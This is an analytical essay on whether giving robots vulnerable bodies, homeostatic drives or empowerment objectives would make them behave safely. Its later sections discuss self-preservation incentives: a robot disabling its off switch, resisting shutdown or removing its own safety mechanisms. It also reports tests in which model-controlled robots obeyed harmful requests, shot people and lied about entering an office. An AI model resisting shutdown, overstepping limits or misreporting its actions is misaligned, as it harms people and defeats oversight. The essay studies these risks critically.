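If a toddler, who is too soft to damage the robot, stands where the shelf was, the fast route is worth 10 points again and the robot takes it. The robot has learned to avoid damage to itself, which protects people only where hurting them would also damage it. Its builders could subtract points for hitting people, but that penalty would work equally well in a robot that never breaks.

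Soft materials shrink the overlap further. A thick cover reduces the force on both the robot and whatever it hits. Because collisions then damage the robot less, its controller can learn less caution. The cockroaches that ran into walls head first similarly had little reason to slow down, because their shells absorbed the impact.

### Learning limits by trial and error

According to Jordan News, Bongard believes that only constant trial and error in the real world can give embodied AI a robust understanding of its own limitations. This is plausible as a claim about skill. A robot that has dropped trays may have learned things about its grip that a simulator would get wrong, and one that has learned it cannot hold a full pan steady is less likely to scald anyone.

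But trial and error suits mistakes that are frequent and do little harm. If a certain way of carrying a pan scalds a person once in 10,000 attempts, the robot needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of scalding anyone and so having even one example to learn from. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, point out that researchers cannot ethically reproduce many unsafe situations with real robots.

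An agent also learns from practice what it can do. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes the hypothesis that people build on their experience of handling objects to develop subtler abilities, "such as manipulating people". If that is right, an agent with a body might learn to manipulate people too.

Bongard (2024) gave a different version of the argument in *The Tip and the Iceberg*, a keynote at a computer vision conference. Adversarial attacks deliberately change an input so that an AI system misreads it, and he blamed their success on a lack of embodiment. In his view, putting a trained network into a robot does not help, because embodiment is about change. A human being grows from one cell into about 36 trillion, and he argued that coping with so much internal change makes external change, such as learning to drive, easy by comparison. On this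 account, safe AI would need a body whose own changes prepare it for new tasks and attacks.

The closest evidence is his 2011 experiment, in which controllers trained in bodies that grew legs coped better with random pushes. Random pushes are much milder than attacks by somebody looking for a weakness, and other kinds of varied training might have worked as well. The argument also concerns only how hard it is to throw an agent off course, which is one part of behavioural safety. This robustness is useful because someone who can fool a robot can make it do harm, but it would also help a robot with a harmful goal pursue that goal more reliably.

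### Weak bodies first

In Jordan News, Bongard advises starting with simple robots and, once they have shown they can act safely, adding to their abilities: "let them have more arms, more legs, give them more tools". This works by limiting what the robot can do, so it needs no assumption about the robot's knowledge or goals. A machine with one weak arm can do little damage even if its controller is bad.

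It is hard to decide when a robot has proved safe enough to be given another arm. Suppose it works for 1,000 hours without injuring anyone. Its true injury rate could still be as high as one in about 330 hours, because a robot with that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of injuring no one in 1,000 hours. A thousand such robots working at the same time would injure about three people an hour.

Adding a limb makes a robot's earlier safety record less relevant. With two arms, the robot can pick up a pan of boiling water that it couldn't lift with one, so its clean record doesn't show that it will handle the pan safely. Cheney and Bongard found in their work on co-design that a change to the body can alter the effect of all the controller's commands. The robot therefore needs a new trial after every addition, and the trials should get longer as the possible injuries get worse.

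People also need to be able to remove the new arm. Alt and colleagues argue that this may be harder with robots than with software, since shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require somebody to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They also warn that a robot with access to its own hardware might remove its safety mechanisms, which is a reason not to give it tools such as screwdrivers early on.

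Even if people do all this well, the argument supports limiting an agent's power, whether or not it has a body. A company can give a software agent permission to read files, then to edit them, and much later to spend money. So the argument for staged access is a good reason to be careful with robots, but it does not make embodiment the only path to safety. Staged access is also in some tension with the "breakneck development" of embodied AI that Bongard supports in Farsight, because long trials at every stage take time, though his purpose is to expose the dangers early enough to put checks in place.

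### Machines that regulate their own condition

Other researchers have developed the idea that vulnerability leads to good conduct much further than Bongard did in his remarks. In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio published *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Homeostasis keeps internal states, such as temperature or blood sugar, within the range an organism needs to survive. According to Wyrick's summary in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), Man and Damasio argue that a machine that has to keep a real or virtual body within such a range acquires a form of vulnerability and self-preservation, and may then adapt, behave intelligently and perhaps show something like empathy.

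Reinforcement learning can express this with a quantity called the drive, D, which grows as the body moves away from its preferred state. The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = β(D_now − D_next)

Here β is a constant that sets the scale of the reward. Suppose the drive, D, is the square of the distance between a robot's battery charge and its preferred level. If the charge is 0.4 below that level, D is 0.16. Recharging to 0.1 below it reduces D by 0.15, to 0.01, so the reward is 0.15β. The robot gets no reward for pleasing its owner unless that also improves its own condition.

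*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines vulnerability as the effect of the body's condition on the agent's ability to look after its body. This effect adds a feedback loop. If a low battery also weakens the motors, for example, the robot has more trouble reaching the charger when it needs it most.

*Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023), by Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others, applied these ideas to artificial empathy. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), by Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the theory. It starts from two conditions of life in a body. First, the agent's sensors, motors and controller are part of the world, so the world can change or break them. Second, the agent drifts towards a terminal state, in which it can never act again, unless it acts to prevent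 this.

By their definition, an ordinary simulated robot is not mortal, because it is reset from outside. A unimal that falls over, for example, starts again in the next episode. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest giving simulated agents sensors that wear out, joints that may fail and an energy store that every action depletes.

They expect that an agent that has to stay alive while its surroundings and its own body change will need a model of what causes what, because it cannot rely on habits suited to one task. Such a model should also help it generalise. They think it possible that the agent would come to care for other agents if those agents affected its chances of survival. They present these ideas as a framework for research.

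### Measuring an agent's options in bits

To connect survival with care, Christov-Moore and colleagues use a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about the future state:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here s is the present state, A is the action, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action and the later state, in bits. It is high if the actions lead to many different later states and the agent's action can be inferred from the later state.

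When the outcome of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-two logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Suppose a robot stands where four corridors meet.

- If it can enter any of them, there are four outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- If an injury leaves it able to reach only two corridors, its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- If it is dead, every command has the same result, and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

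An agent that tries to keep this number high will avoid death without a separate reward for staying alive. It will also avoid situations that lead towards death, if it looks far enough ahead. The same calculation works for sequences of actions. A robot planning over an hour may choose differently from one planning over a second.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect such an agent to be wary of irreversible acts, because these close off possible futures. A broken glass jar, for example, is much harder to restore than an opened one. They regard this wariness as a safeguard against drastic gambles.

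However, an act can be irreversible for somebody else while leaving the agent's own options intact. If the robot breaks a neighbour's jar, it loses no options unless it had a use for the jar. Permanently disabling its own off switch is also irreversible, yet it preserves the robot's options. A guardrail based on the agent's options therefore protects other people only if harming them would also reduce those options.

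### From one's own options to other people's

Suppose two of the four corridors lie behind a heavy door that only a caretaker can open. With the caretaker's help, the robot can reach all four and has 2 bits of empowerment. If the caretaker falls ill, the robot's empowerment drops to 1 bit. The robot therefore has a reason to fetch medicine and to avoid knocking the caretaker over. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that, over long periods, agents that preserve each other's ability to act can reach more futures than agents that work alone or fight.

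This step requires interdependence, as they acknowledge when they limit the claim to "sufficiently interdependent" settings. If the robot has an arm that can open the door, its empowerment is 2 bits whether or not the caretaker is well, so it no longer has a reason to help. This is awkward for a programme that adds arms and tools as the robot proves itself, since each addition may reduce the robot's need for people. A very capable machine, whose conduct matters most, might not need people at all.

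Christov-Moore and colleagues also make an argument that relies less on exchange. An agent cannot perfectly predict or control even its own body, so the boundary between itself and the world depends partly on what it can predict and coordinate with. The agent may come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself, much as people quickly identify with someone who moves in time with them.

Predictability is a risky basis for care, though. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other agents usually make the results of an agent's actions less certain, which lowers its empowerment, but that its empowerment can stay high if they behave in highly regular or submissive ways. In the corridor example, suppose a child grabs the robot half the time and pushes it into one of the four corridors at random. The robot then ends up in the corridor it intended with probability 5/8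 and in each of the other corridors with probability 1/8, so its empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.45. It could restore the full 2 bits by persuading the child to stop or by confining the child.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) compares agents that maximise their own empowerment with agents that maximise another's. Researchers have to specify whose empowerment the altruistic agents maximise, so the altruism is built into the objective. Such an objective may be useful, but it does not show that care for others grows out of an agent's concern for itself.

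### Simulations of agents that can starve

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation of an agent with a pet. The agent tried to maximize the variety of its future actions and states, and it gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move around more. The researchers did not give it a goal of helping, but they counted the pet's states as part of the variety it was maximizing, so giving the pet more freedom directly increased the agent's score.

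Yoshida and Man tested the origin of helping more directly, using pairs of simulated agents that had to keep up their energy. They based the set-up on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, could eat food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which had no other supply. In the simplest version, each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step. The trial ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

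The researchers varied what the Possessor knew and what it wanted. In one condition it regulated only its own energy. In another, it could also observe the Partner's energy. In a third, it could not observe the Partner's energy, but its own drive included the Partner's:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

A fourth condition combined observation with this coupling.

In this version, low energy adds about 2.9 to an agent's drive. If the Possessor is full and the Partner is hungry, passing food lowers the combined drive by half of that, about 1.5, and eating does not lower it. If both are hungry, eating lowers it by 2.9 and passing by 1.5, so the Possessor does best to eat first and then share. Without the coupling, passing food never helps the Possessor.

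The Possessor helped the Partner only with the coupling, and this was also true when it had to carry food along a row of five positions and when both agents could move freely in two dimensions. In another experiment, the Possessor saw only the Partner's outward "expression", a list of five numbers, and learned to interpret it by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. The table gives the average number of steps the pairs survived in the row of five positions. The ranges cover two ways of supplying the Partner's expression.

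| The Possessor's relation to the Partner | After learning to interpret expressions | Without learning to interpret them |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the Partner, no coupling | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupled, no observation | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observes and coupled | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The low figures are about what we would expect if the Partner never ate. An agent in this version loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies at −1, so one that starts at its preferred level of 0 and never eats lasts about 333 steps. Seeing the Partner go hungry made no useful difference to the Possessor's behaviour.

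This is a problem for the idea that vulnerability leads to care. All the agents were vulnerable, but those that looked after only themselves did not help. Yoshida and Man conclude that agents like these need an additional coupling mechanism. The coupling would probably also work without the vulnerability, since an agent driven only to reduce the Partner's hunger would still have a reason to pass food. The Possessor's own body did help in one way, because the Possessor used its own states to learn to read the Partner's expressions. But this relied on both agents expressing hunger in exactly the same way, which a battery-powered robot and a person do not do.

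The experiment gave the agents little reason to value a shared future, so it is not a decisive test of the theory of Christov-Moore and colleagues. The Partner's death ended the trial for both agents, but the Possessor's reward was the fall in its own drive. Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up over a trial to the difference between its drive at the start and its drive at the end. A well-fed Possessor therefore lost almost no reward when the trial ended.

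When both agents could move freely, they depended on each other, because an accident could disable either one and leave it needing the other to feed it. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the learning algorithm gave a reward 500 steps away less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Agents that plan much further ahead might learn to keep a rescuer alive. If they did so without coupled drives, that would be much better evidence for the theory.

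Wyrick also links helping to shared outcomes. In a small cooperative game where energy loss stood in for distress, neural networks developed patterns that responded both to their own distress and to another player's. Making the players depend on each other and limiting the size of the networks encouraged these patterns. The result suggests how a network might represent another's distress, but because the networks learned from labelled examples, it doesn't show whether a body at risk would motivate a network to help.

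*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes a mortal agent for which language matters because a partner's response to its words affects its bodily condition. The agent therefore depends on someone else, as the theory requires, but this dependence also gives it a reason to say false things if they get the response it needs.

### Self-preservation and the off switch

The most serious objection is that self-preservation is a classic reason to expect an AI system to resist being switched off. The robot in the corridors has 0 bits of empowerment if it is permanently shut down and 2 if its off switch is disabled. It also has a reason to acquire spare batteries, keys and money, because they increase the number of futures it can reach. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay switched on, because it cannot achieve the goal otherwise, but a homeostatic agent has survival itself as a goal.

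Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. But these are not the only two options, since people could also try to build an agent that avoids harming others and does not mind being switched off. Shared priorities can also cause conflict, as when two people who both want to survive have only one life jacket.

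Engineers might make shutdown harmless by promising to restart the robot with its memory intact, but that would remove the threat that was supposed to make it careful. A robot with a backed-up controller loses little in a crash, because its owner can copy the program into a new body. Beaulieu and Kriegman similarly point out that a phone is not harmed when its battery runs out. Christov-Moore and colleagues answer that a terminal state is relative to the agent, so outside help that restores its parts does not count. But an agent with a good model of the world would know that it could be repaired. To keep it at risk, its builders would have to withhold repairs and backups or mislead it about them, which would give it more reason to fear being shut down.

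Animals show that having a body is not enough to make an agent behave safely. A vulnerable body does not stop predators or soldiers from killing, and fear for one's own safety is a common cause of violence. Empathy does not always prevent violence either. Wyrick notes that sharing others' feelings can produce bias and favouritism towards one's own group, and that someone overwhelmed by another's pain may try to escape the distress instead of helping.

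A defender of Bongard can answer that calling embodiment the only path to safety means it is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Violent animals do not refute that claim, but a capable machine that behaved safely without ever having had a body to lose would count against it. The conduct of language models is therefore relevant.

### Robots run by language models

A language model that controls a robot has a body only in a minimal sense. It learned mainly from text and images, and damage to the robot usually has no consequences for the model. In tests in 2026, such models often did dangerous things when controlling robots.

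In some tests, researchers ask a machine to do something unsafe. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes RoboHarm, in which Robocurve gave three models control of real robot arms and asked them to perform five dangerous actions, including stabbing a doll that stood in for a person. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab the doll and none of its 80 other requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 2 of 100. The doll task was the only one whose wording named a violent act and the only one with a humanlike target, so the test cannot show which of these led Fable to refuse.

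*Inspect Robots* (2026) reports a similar result for six models. Apart from a task with a doll, none refused any of the unsafe instructions more than 5 per cent of the time. A clumsy robot may fail to carry out a dangerous request it has accepted, but that protection is disappearing as physical skill quickly improves. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points on four ordinary handling tasks.

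Other tests give the model an ordinary job in which something can go wrong. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich gave 23 models 12,279 planning tasks. Even the best planner, which failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 per cent of the tasks, produced dangerous plans for 28.3 per cent.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found harmful and dishonest conduct when Claude models controlled their simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The scenarios were designed to expose failures, so these figures do not estimate how often the models would behave this way in normal use.

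Different models can behave very differently in the same body. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), five models controlled a simulated delivery robot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking its way. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot him in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. The robot was the same, so the difference must come from the models and their training.

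The three models that never fired showed restraint without having learned it through a vulnerable body. This is only weak evidence against the view that such a body is necessary, because never shooting anyone in a few simulated scenes is a very low standard for safe conduct, and zero shootings in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent.

The failures do not refute Bongard either, who said in 2024 that putting trained networks into robots misses the point. Agents without bodies can also do harm, for instance by deleting somebody's files or sending private data to the wrong person.

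These cases of harm by robots and software agents do not test whether being at risk makes an agent safer. The robots' controllers had not learned from danger to the robots, and we cannot tell from a software agent's mistake whether the same agent would have been more careful with a body. To test the claim properly, researchers would train two groups of robots with the same kind of controller on the same tasks, but make damage permanent in only one group. They would then count how often each group harmed others in unfamiliar situations where doing so had no consequences for the robot.
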